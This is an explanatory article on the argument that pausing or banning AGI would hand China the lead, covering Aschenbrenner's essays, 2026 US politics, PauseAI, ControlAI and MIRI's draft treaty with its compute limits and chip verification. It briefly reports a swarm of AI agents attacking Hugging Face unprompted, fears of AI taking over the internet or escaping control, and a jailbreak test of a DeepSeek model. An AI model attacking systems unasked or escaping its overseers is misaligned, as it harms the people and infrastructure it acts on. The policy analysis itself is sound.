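# The China objection to pausing or banning AGI, and activists' replies

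## The argument that a pause would hand the lead to China

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across most fields. Laboratories in the United States and China are competing for the lead in this research. Some campaigners, scientists and politicians want governments to halt it, mainly because they doubt that anyone could control a system so much cleverer than its makers. Their opponents raise the China objection, which is that China will not stop. If the United States and its allies hold back, they say, Chinese laboratories will take the lead, and the Chinese Communist Party will gain whatever power superintelligence brings.

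The strength of the objection depends on the kind of halt. A pause is a temporary halt to training more capable AI models, which governments would lift once stated conditions are met. A ban is a legal prohibition on building AGI or superintelligence, either with no end date or until developers can show that it is safe. Neither would take away the models that people already use. A country would adopt a unilateral pause whatever others do, and a conditional pause only if named others also halt. The objection to a unilateral pause is simple, because China could keep going. Someone who objects to a conditional pause has to give a reason to think that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat. Activist groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI say they want a mutual halt.

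Since September 2026 the White House has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), from Speaker of the House Mike Johnson, calls the AI executives at that meeting "super intelligence industry leaders", and ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes "superintelligence" as the administration's preferred term for AI. So an American official who promises to win at superintelligence may only mean having the best AI models.

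### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the objection its fullest form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that he published in June 2024. The chapter on China comes down to five premises:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage.
2. China can compete for it.
3. If an authoritarian government wins, its victory could be permanent.
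4. A treaty to hold everyone back would not last, because breaking it would be too tempting.
5. Only a comfortable lead over China gives the United States time to make superintelligence safe.

If all five are true, a country that gives up its lead gives up its safety too.

Aschenbrenner illustrates the military advantage with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. According to *Situational Awareness*, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, working as billions of automated scientists, to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Each year of lead would then equal at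 least ten years of ordinary weapons development, so a lead of two or three years would reproduce the Gulf War gap. He thinks such a lead would defeat even a nuclear deterrent, because better sensors could find the quietest submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage the missiles. If AI systems begin to improve AI systems very quickly, in an "intelligence explosion", he finds it plausible that a lead of months would be enough.

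Aschenbrenner argued that China could compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. By 2024 Chinese factories had shown that they could make 7-nanometre chips, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and he reckoned that Huawei's best AI chip was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. He thought this gap would not stop China from competing, because making the chips accounts for a small part of what a data centre costs. He worried more about electricity. The largest training clusters he foresaw would draw 100 gigawatts, and over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States has. American laboratories might develop better algorithms, giving them an advantage equal to a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger, but he thought their security was so poor that China could steal the algorithms.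 The key ideas, he wrote, could pass "in a one-hour call". China might also steal the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, and then it would not need to train its own.

The argument assumes that a dictatorship with AGI would be permanent because it would no longer need human soldiers and police. Dictatorships have fallen because people rebelled, or because soldiers or police turned on the ruler. A perfectly obedient robotic army would remove that danger, and AI could also watch every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner says that he does not know what the right values are, and his argument does not depend on American values being the right ones. He wants to preserve a world in which people can still find out that they were wrong.

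Aschenbrenner calls hopes of a safety treaty "fanciful", though his reasoning, most of it in a footnote, is better than his tone. He argues that the arms control of the 1980s worked because it left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building some more gained very little. If they had disarmed to zero, a secret crash programme could have let one country overpower everyone else. He thinks a halt on AI would be like disarming to zero. If a few months' lead decides everything, each government has an overwhelming reason to reach superintelligence first by leaving the agreement or secretly breaking it, and an equally strong reason to fear that the other will. He calls this breakout. The technical answer is verification, in which each party checks on the others, but his chapter does not discuss how inspectors might do it.

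He argues that with a lead of only two months, the United States would race through the intelligence explosion with no margin. If the lead were two years, it could "cash in" part of the advantage, for example by stopping for six months at a critical moment or by moving computing power from making models stronger to making them safe. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

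The strongest version of the China objection does not rule out every pause. Its five premises are all consistent with a pause by the leading country that uses up only part of its lead.

### How far ahead the United States is

The size of the American lead therefore matters. The most detailed account from 2026 is *2028*, a policy paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It puts American systems "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, but adds that such estimates are uncertain. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and wants Washington to tighten the rules against them, so its estimate deserves some caution. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given a cruder estimate, that Chinese models can be 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones, which is hard to convert into a lead in months.

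Compared with the forecast of 2024, China's position is odd, because it has stayed close in models without outbuilding anyone in chips. The gap in chips is very large. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, without counting the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. China still lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Yet the gap in models seems, if anything, to have narrowed since Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* noted that a Chinese model had reached the level of GPT-4 more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. The earlier and later gaps were measured differently, so the comparison between them is weak evidence.

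Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese laboratories get American technology in other ways. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This is possible because US export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. Chinese laboratories have also used thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Aschenbrenner expected theft and feared for secret algorithms and weights. Anthropic describes something close to theft, but mostly of chips and model outputs.

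*2028* then describes two futures. In one, Washington closes these loopholes and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China gets that year's capabilities only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington does nothing, Chinese models stay a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting them faster in its economy and army. Anthropic prefers the first partly for safety reasons, arguing that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate.

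A little arithmetic shows what these leads would buy. Suppose that both countries improve their models at the same pace and the United States is L months ahead. If it slows to a fraction f of that pace and China carries on as before, China draws level after

L / (1 − f) months.

If "several" months means six, a complete unilateral halt (f = 0) uses up the lead in six months, half speed in a year, and three-quarters speed in two years. With a lead of 18 months, half speed could last three years. On present figures, the China objection is right that a long unilateral pause would hand over the lead. But a moderate slowdown would use up the lead much more slowly than its critics tend to suggest.

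But the formula assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's, which is doubtful. The forecasting group AI Futures argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow China as well, partly because the American models available to Chinese companies would be less capable. Anthropic's own evidence on distillation supports this. If Chinese laboratories keep up largely by copying American models, they will find it harder to pull ahead once they have caught up and have nothing left to copy, particularly with so few chips of their own. Objectors who say that China relies on American models therefore cannot also assume that it would advance just as fast without them. Chinese laboratories could still pull ahead, since Anthropic also credits them with world-class talent and cheap, abundant energy.

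*Situational Awareness* says that unless American laboratories improve their security, China will match whatever they build. On that view, until they do, racing speeds up China's progress as well as America's.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be decisive

The argument rests mainly on the claim that the leader takes everything, which critics have challenged. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics matter as well.

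The best answer is that Aschenbrenner does give a mechanism, research sped up tenfold or more, and that there is now a first case of a lead of months bringing a real advantage. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them into attacks by itself. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

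A tenfold speed-up in research is also a long way from disarming a nuclear power, because factories still have to turn designs into weapons. The Gulf War comparison holds only if the speed-up carries over to tanks and missiles. Aschenbrenner expects rapidly multiplying robot factories to make this possible, but he also says China is better than the United States at building things, so industrial strength may partly offset an American lead in software or add to a Chinese one. Anthropic describes a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line, and says adoption and worldwide sales matter along with how intelligent the models are. If that is right, falling behind for a year would be damaging, perhaps very damaging, but not decisive.

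Apart from the risk of conquest, safety is another reason to care who leads. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which a DeepSeek model, under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. This is good evidence that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but weaker evidence that Chinese engineers would lose control of a superintelligence or that American ones would keep it. Bauschard asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to overwhelm every other source of national strength, we should assume that the United States will still control it. Aschenbrenner would reply that a lead provides time to solve this problem, but that works only if the lead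 is long enough and the leader actually uses it for that purpose.

Another criticism is that talk like this helps create the race it describes. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for ignoring the security dilemma, in which steps one country takes in self-defence look like aggression to its rival, who then arms in turn. Aschenbrenner would answer that Beijing will learn what AI is worth from soaring revenues and trillion-dollar clusters, whatever American essayists write. Some history supports him, since Anthropic notes that China launched its big semiconductor programmes years before the United States restricted chip exports. But a country can want a chip industry without running a crash programme for superintelligence, and in 2024 Aschenbrenner himself was still writing "if and when" the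 Party wakes up to AGI. The critic can also cite Aschenbrenner's own last footnote, where he warns that as one side nears superintelligence, the other has a strong incentive to attack its data centres. A plan to win by a wide margin strengthens that incentive until the plan succeeds.

His timing also drew doubts. *Situational Awareness* puts AGI at around 2027, with a question mark. Those doubts carry less weight now, because Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had sped up progress drastically since the summer. But short timelines support both sides of the argument, since they raise the stakes of falling behind and of building AGI before anyone knows how to control it.

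### The objection in Washington, autumn 2026

Amodei (2026) put the question to American politicians in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He called for slower improvement in what AI models can do. His two reasons were the speed-up just mentioned and an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to attack it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

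Amodei proposed pacing AI development, not pausing or banning it. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he said. The first step was for outside evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to. The second was for companies in democracies to adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could take that time without losing its lead.

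The arithmetic above makes that hard for a country several months ahead, unless China slows down too. Amodei saw the difficulty. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay also asked Washington to bar sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. This turns Aschenbrenner's fifth premise into a programme of widening the lead and using some of it for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed Amodei, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asking the government for help with international coordination.

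The replies from Washington all cited China, but they opposed different things.

President Donald Trump opposed nearly all restraints on AI. On 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, adding that "the only one that is happy about it is China". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, presents his remarks as a rejection of government oversight in general, on the ground that oversight would let China overtake America. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Yet his administration had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's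 more advanced models, according to the same report, and he boasted of having stopped the company from doing bad things.

House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed an emergency moratorium imposed by Congress, which Amodei had not asked for. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said on CNN on 13 September, according to the fullest version of the quotation, in ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, took this as a warning about regulation in general, but Johnson's objection was narrower, and he suggested meeting with the companies to find "the right balance" instead of a moratorium. His argument is sound enough against a unilateral halt, but it does not apply to placing evaluators inside companies or to a slowdown short enough to preserve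 the US lead.

ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that on 8 September, before the essay appeared, Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". He responded to the essay in an interview on 3 October. Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese" and that managing the risks is the laboratories' own job. Asked about executives who want regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." That reply is hard to reconcile with his concern about the lead. A voluntary slowdown would reduce the US lead as much as a compulsory one, and probably more, since careful companies would also fall behind careless ones at home. Bessent objected to alarm from people who offered no remedy, and to Washington supplying one.

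Trump went further in late September, when, according to Stan, he said he did not want any AI safety deal with China, although he had agreed with Xi Jinping on a system for alerting each other to serious incidents. This differs from the position Johnson defended on CNN. Someone whose only worry is that China would carry on has every reason to want an agreement that it would stop. To reject that agreement, one has to believe either that China would break it, which is Aschenbrenner's point about breakout, or that the United States is better off racing even against a rival willing to stop.

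## How PauseAI and ControlAI answer

PauseAI is an international network of volunteers who protest and lobby for a halt to the most powerful AI. ControlAI is a policy group that briefs politicians and drafts proposals. Both say the China objection does not address what they are asking for, which is a halt that binds China too.

### A halt that includes China

PauseAI's *FAQ* answers the question "If we Pause, what about China?" by saying that PauseAI mainly wants an international pause under a treaty, which China would have to sign. PauseAI (2024) wanted every member of the United Nations to sign. PauseAI (2025) called American and Chinese involvement crucial, and asked for a faster process that no single country could veto. Those two positions are hard to reconcile, because a halt without the United States or China would not be worth much, so each has a veto in practice. PauseAI US, a separate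 organisation, also wants a treaty, and Elmore, in *Pause World*, thinks that even a treaty between only the United States and China would be a strong base to build on.

Other well-known advocates make the same argument. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, say they want enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt that none would lose by it, rather than one country stopping alone and falling behind. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, proposes conditional pauses so that nobody has to go first. Company leaders would agree to one, then the United States and China would, and then the rest of the world would join.

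Scott Alexander quotes all of them in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026. The opponent of a pause keeps denouncing a unilateral one, even though the supporter keeps describing a mutual one. The supporter suggests better objections, such as that China might refuse to sign or might cheat, but the opponent ignores them. Finally the supporter says, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" and asks the opponent to name someone who does.

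PauseAI wrote in its 2024 proposal that individual countries, especially the United States, "can and should implement this measure right now", and the sentence was still there in February 2025. The proposal added that nobody can expect a country to pause for long while others carry on, a point PauseAI (2026) repeats. This suggests that PauseAI would have welcomed a short American pause as a step towards a global one. Its leaders have since seemed less keen on a unilateral pause. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes agree that "pausing unilaterally is no long-term answer". But some pause campaigners, speaking in a personal capacity, say that even a unilateral American pause would make the world safer than no pause, because foreign laboratories would lose the American research they imitate.

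A much clearer example is the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI. It defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, so the ban also covers AGI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit of training compute. PauseAI used the same figure in 2024 to identify models stronger than GPT-4, so the pause would cover every new frontier model. It would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and had set its rules.

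According to Sanders and Casar's summary, neither the ban nor the pause depends on what other countries do, but American policy would be to seek international agreements and to use export controls and other means to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar acknowledged resistance to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. He also said that letting companies make voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair answer to the companies, but it doesn't address the concern about China.

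The China objection therefore applies to this bill, although opponents who raise it against PauseAI have usually misread PauseAI's position. A complete American halt could use up the American lead over China in about six months. A new cabinet department could easily take longer than that to open, and the ban would continue permanently. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but opposes the bill as a "permanent, unilateral ban". Sanders and Casar could have written a conditional pause that took effect once China adopted a matching law.

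### Whether anyone wins the race

Campaigners also argue that no country would win a race to superintelligence if nobody can control it, since it would be as dangerous to the country that builds it as to everyone else. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) makes this argument part of MIRI's case for a treaty. Some AI company employees agree, including Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who thinks it likely that "no nation will win, and we will all lose together" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

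A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose the United States and China must each either pause or race. If both pause, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it wins and gets 5, while the other gets 0. But if either country races, there is a probability p that the superintelligence escapes control, in which case both get −15 instead.

The table gives the American payoffs, and the Chinese ones mirror them. The first number in each cell is the payoff if the winner is certain to keep control (p = 0), and the second is the payoff if the winner has an even chance of losing it (p = 0.5).

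| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 3 / 3 | 0 / −7.5 |
| United States races | 5 / −5 | 1 / −7 |

When p = 0, the United States does better by racing whether China pauses (5 points against 3) or races (1 against 0). The same is true for China, so both race and get 1 point each, though they would each get 3 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the contest between the companies in the same way.

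With p = 0.5, the game changes. If China pauses, the United States would be foolish to race, because it would get −5 points instead of 3. Neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause, so the pause is stable. Unfortunately, a mutual race is stable too. If China is racing, the danger exists whatever the United States does, and racing is slightly better for it than pausing (−7 versus −7.5). Whether the two countries pause or race depends on what each expects the other to do.

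The change comes at p = 10%. Racing alone is worth 5 − 20p, which is less than the 3 points of a mutual pause once p is above 0.1. Beyond that point a country should pause if it thinks that the probability of the other pausing is greater than

(1 − p) / (19p − 1).

If p is 20%, it needs to put that probability above 29%. If p is 50%, about 6% is enough. So the more frightened both countries are, the less they need to trust each other. Someone who fears a Chinese victory nearly as much as a loss of control, as Aschenbrenner does when he warns of permanent dictatorship, would consider pausing alone much worse and would want far better evidence that China had stopped.

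All this assumes that both governments see the same danger. Suppose instead that Washington puts p at 50% and Beijing puts it at 1%. If the United States pauses, Beijing expects 4.8 points from racing and 3 from pausing. If the United States races, Beijing expects 0.84 from racing and −0.15 from pausing, so it races either way. Washington can work this out, so it races too, at odds it considers terrible. Telling Americans that nobody wins the race doesn't prevent this, because the Chinese government has to believe it too, and each government has to know that the other does. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, concludes that someone needs to make China "properly scared". The government that doesn't see the danger could just as well be the American one, since Trump called the danger a hoax.

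Experts also disagree on p. In a large survey that Smith cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 percent, and the average was between 15 and 20 percent. With these payoffs, those estimates are close to the value of p at which one game turns into the other.

But a government can want an enforceable treaty without being frightened. Even at a 1% risk, Beijing would prefer a mutual pause (a payoff of 3) to a mutual race (0.84). It would cheat if it could get away with it, and fear would do little to prevent that, so the treaty would have to rely on inspections and penalties.

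### Whether the trailing country would accept

The table treats the two countries as equals, but the United States is ahead. A country that expects to win a mutual race will value it at closer to 5 points than 1, and may prefer it to a pause, while one that expects to lose will value it at closer to 0. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue argues that China has the stronger incentive to pause because it is losing. If that is right, the United States is the country that needs persuading, which fits Trump's refusal of a safety deal.

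The weakness is in giving both countries 3 points for the pause. A halt to training would leave the United States with better models and far more chips to run them on. Beijing might therefore see a pause as a promise to stay second, and a permanent ban as making that promise permanent. It would still accept if it thought it was about to lose, but it would rather wait if it expected its own chips and cheap electricity to close the gap.

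If the treaty gave China better terms by letting it keep building up its chip industry, China would grow stronger during the pause and become better able to break out of it. If the treaty also stopped chip development, it would preserve the American advantage, so negotiators would have to offer China something else, such as access to tested American models or a guaranteed share of the economic gains.

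PauseAI also argues that a government that values control so highly has all the more reason to fear a technology nobody can control. Its FAQ points out that China did not allow chatbots until September 2023 and has stricter AI rules than almost any other country. This shows that Beijing will regulate AI companies when it wants to, but it is weak evidence that Beijing would agree to a halt, because a government can censor chatbots and still want the most powerful model in the world.

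### ControlAI's plan

The two groups divide the work. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for an international pause:

1. a visible public mandate
2. agreement among elites that pausing is responsible
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive
4. a technical and legal framework ready for use
5. the capacity to turn a shocking event into political action

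PauseAI works mainly on the first, third and fifth, and leaves most of the rest to experts and policy groups like ControlAI. It does this by showing politicians that their voters care. That could make the US government willing to sign, but it does much less to bring in China, because Chinese leaders do not face voters in the same way.

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. Phase 0 is a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Each country would license AI development above set amounts of training compute and restrict AI that improves itself. Developers would have to make a valid case that a system was safe before releasing it. A national regulator, independent of politicians, could shut down training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company. A treaty would commit countries to these measures. Phase 1 sets out how to reach stable international cooperation,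 including a joint project on making AI safe, and Phase 2 sets out how to develop powerful AI that people can control. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, earlier helped draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban AI systems above a certain amount of compute.

Parts of this fit China's political system badly, such as the independent regulator. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party. In 2020 they stopped the finance company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulation. No agency would stop a training run that Party leaders wanted.

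Provinces may also ignore a rule that Beijing wants. Local officials win promotion by producing growth and investment, and a leading AI laboratory brings both. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry, until the central government sent its own inspectors. AI companies could cheat too, for instance by using grey-market chips to train parts of a model separately, with each part below the licensing limit, and then joining them.

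Neither problem rules out a treaty. International inspectors already visit China's civil nuclear plants, working with Chinese agencies that are as much under Party control as any other. Central control can even help, since the Party has committees inside technology companies and could use them to enforce a halt it really wanted.

A change of mind by China's government would be harder to deal with. China has a reason to keep an agreement while it depends on foreign chips, but that reason weakens as its own factories improve, and twenty years gives them ample time to do so. Other countries also leave agreements when their priorities change, as the United States did when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because missile defence had come to matter more to it. *A Narrow Path* does not address the danger of a government defecting until Phase 1, though the treaty has to hold from Phase 0.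 Rewards for staying in, such as access to advanced chips and tested models, would have to start in Phase 0 too.

### The letter from the laboratories

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which gathered more than 1,300 signatures. The signatories warned that AI research might soon run by itself, faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

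The letter fell far short of PauseAI's demand because it asked nobody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Soares thought the letter was still "softpedaling" the danger. But the signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the request. Despite commercial reasons to keep racing, they had accepted the premise of the China objection, that nobody wants to slow down alone, and concluded that governments should make a joint slowdown possible.

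One signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, thought an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. Society Speaks' *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) records that in March he had asked advocates of a pause what test would have to be met to end it, and who would decide. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue suggests agreeing in advance on "red lines" that would start a pause and "green lines" that would end it. PauseAI would end the pause once people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. It acknowledges in its proposal that this may never happen and says that nobody should ever train the systems in that case, so a government that signed might be agreeing to a ban.

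The think tank IFP found the word "pacing" vague and tried to make it usable. Its proposal would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. When a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI. Progress might still be much faster than it is today. IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance. It also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools to lengthen the American lead and gain leverage, so China would be discussing a slowdown with a country openly trying to pull further ahead.

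## MIRI's draft agreement and how compliance would be checked

A government will only join a mutual halt if it can check whether the others are cheating. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has given the most detailed account of how to do this. In November 2025 the team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a full draft treaty with commentary. A version appeared in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026).

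The United States and China would join first and run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Other countries would join later, partly because members would refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. MIRI thinks the halt has to become global because a pause by the two countries alone might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

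The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book carries an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It sets the same limits on training, but a council of 15 countries would decide most things by majority vote, so the other members could outvote both superpowers. Giving each superpower a veto is more realistic, though it makes inspections harder.

### The limits on training

Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the working rules count training compute instead:

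- Up to 10²² FLOP, developers may train a model without asking anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must first show the agency their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on the site must both approve.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

The draft agreement would allow up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models. People could keep using these models, however much compute was used to train them. The agency could also make exceptions for things like medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

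These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill starts at 10²⁵. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the team would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure that until a model exists, which may be too late. It also says that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs, and that even a limit of 10²⁴ is a gamble.

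The agency could propose new limits, which either government could veto. In an emergency, its head could change the limits at once, for up to thirty days. The halt has no end date and might last decades. The paper suggests lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), experts agree that their methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse. Both governments would have to agree to amend the treaty, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely. The other's only remedy would be to leave the treaty.

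### Finding the chips

Governments can check training compute because big training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to produce those processors, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory, through packaging and testing, to a declared data centre. If they could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would need approval to move chips, and even a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. The council could also cap annual production to stop countries from stockpiling.

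For chips already in use, the draft would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared facility, under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

How much could somebody do without declaring anything? The time a training run takes is

training compute / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation).

An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, which developers can use for training. If it achieves half that rate, which the authors call realistic but optimistic, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and need 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years, to reach 10²⁴ operations.

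| Undeclared chips | Time to 10²² FLOP (monitoring starts) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (illegal above this) | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would therefore reach the limit in under two weeks, perhaps before anyone noticed. The violator would still be far from breakout, with a model trained on less compute than DeepSeek-R1. The cluster would have to stay hidden for more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

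Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s by looking at satellite images, waste heat and electricity use. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A thousand H100s draw only about 700 kilowatts, so inspectors would rely more on sales records and on interviews with the people who build and cool data centres. The draft gives countries 120 days to declare everything, but according to its appendix, the search for the smallest clusters is expected to take two years.

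A cheater could also spread the work over many small clusters, each below the declaration limit, and connect them over the internet. The original draft banned this but did little to make it detectable. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore also requires clusters to be declared if they have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI's simulations, this nearly doubles the cost of cheating and forces the cheater to run five times as many sites. The cheater would then need technicians at tens of thousands of sites, and any of them might reveal the operation.

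Chips that have already disappeared from the records are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling for the first time before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He wrote in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Senators also asked why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in June 2025. Huang replied that when Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres, "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

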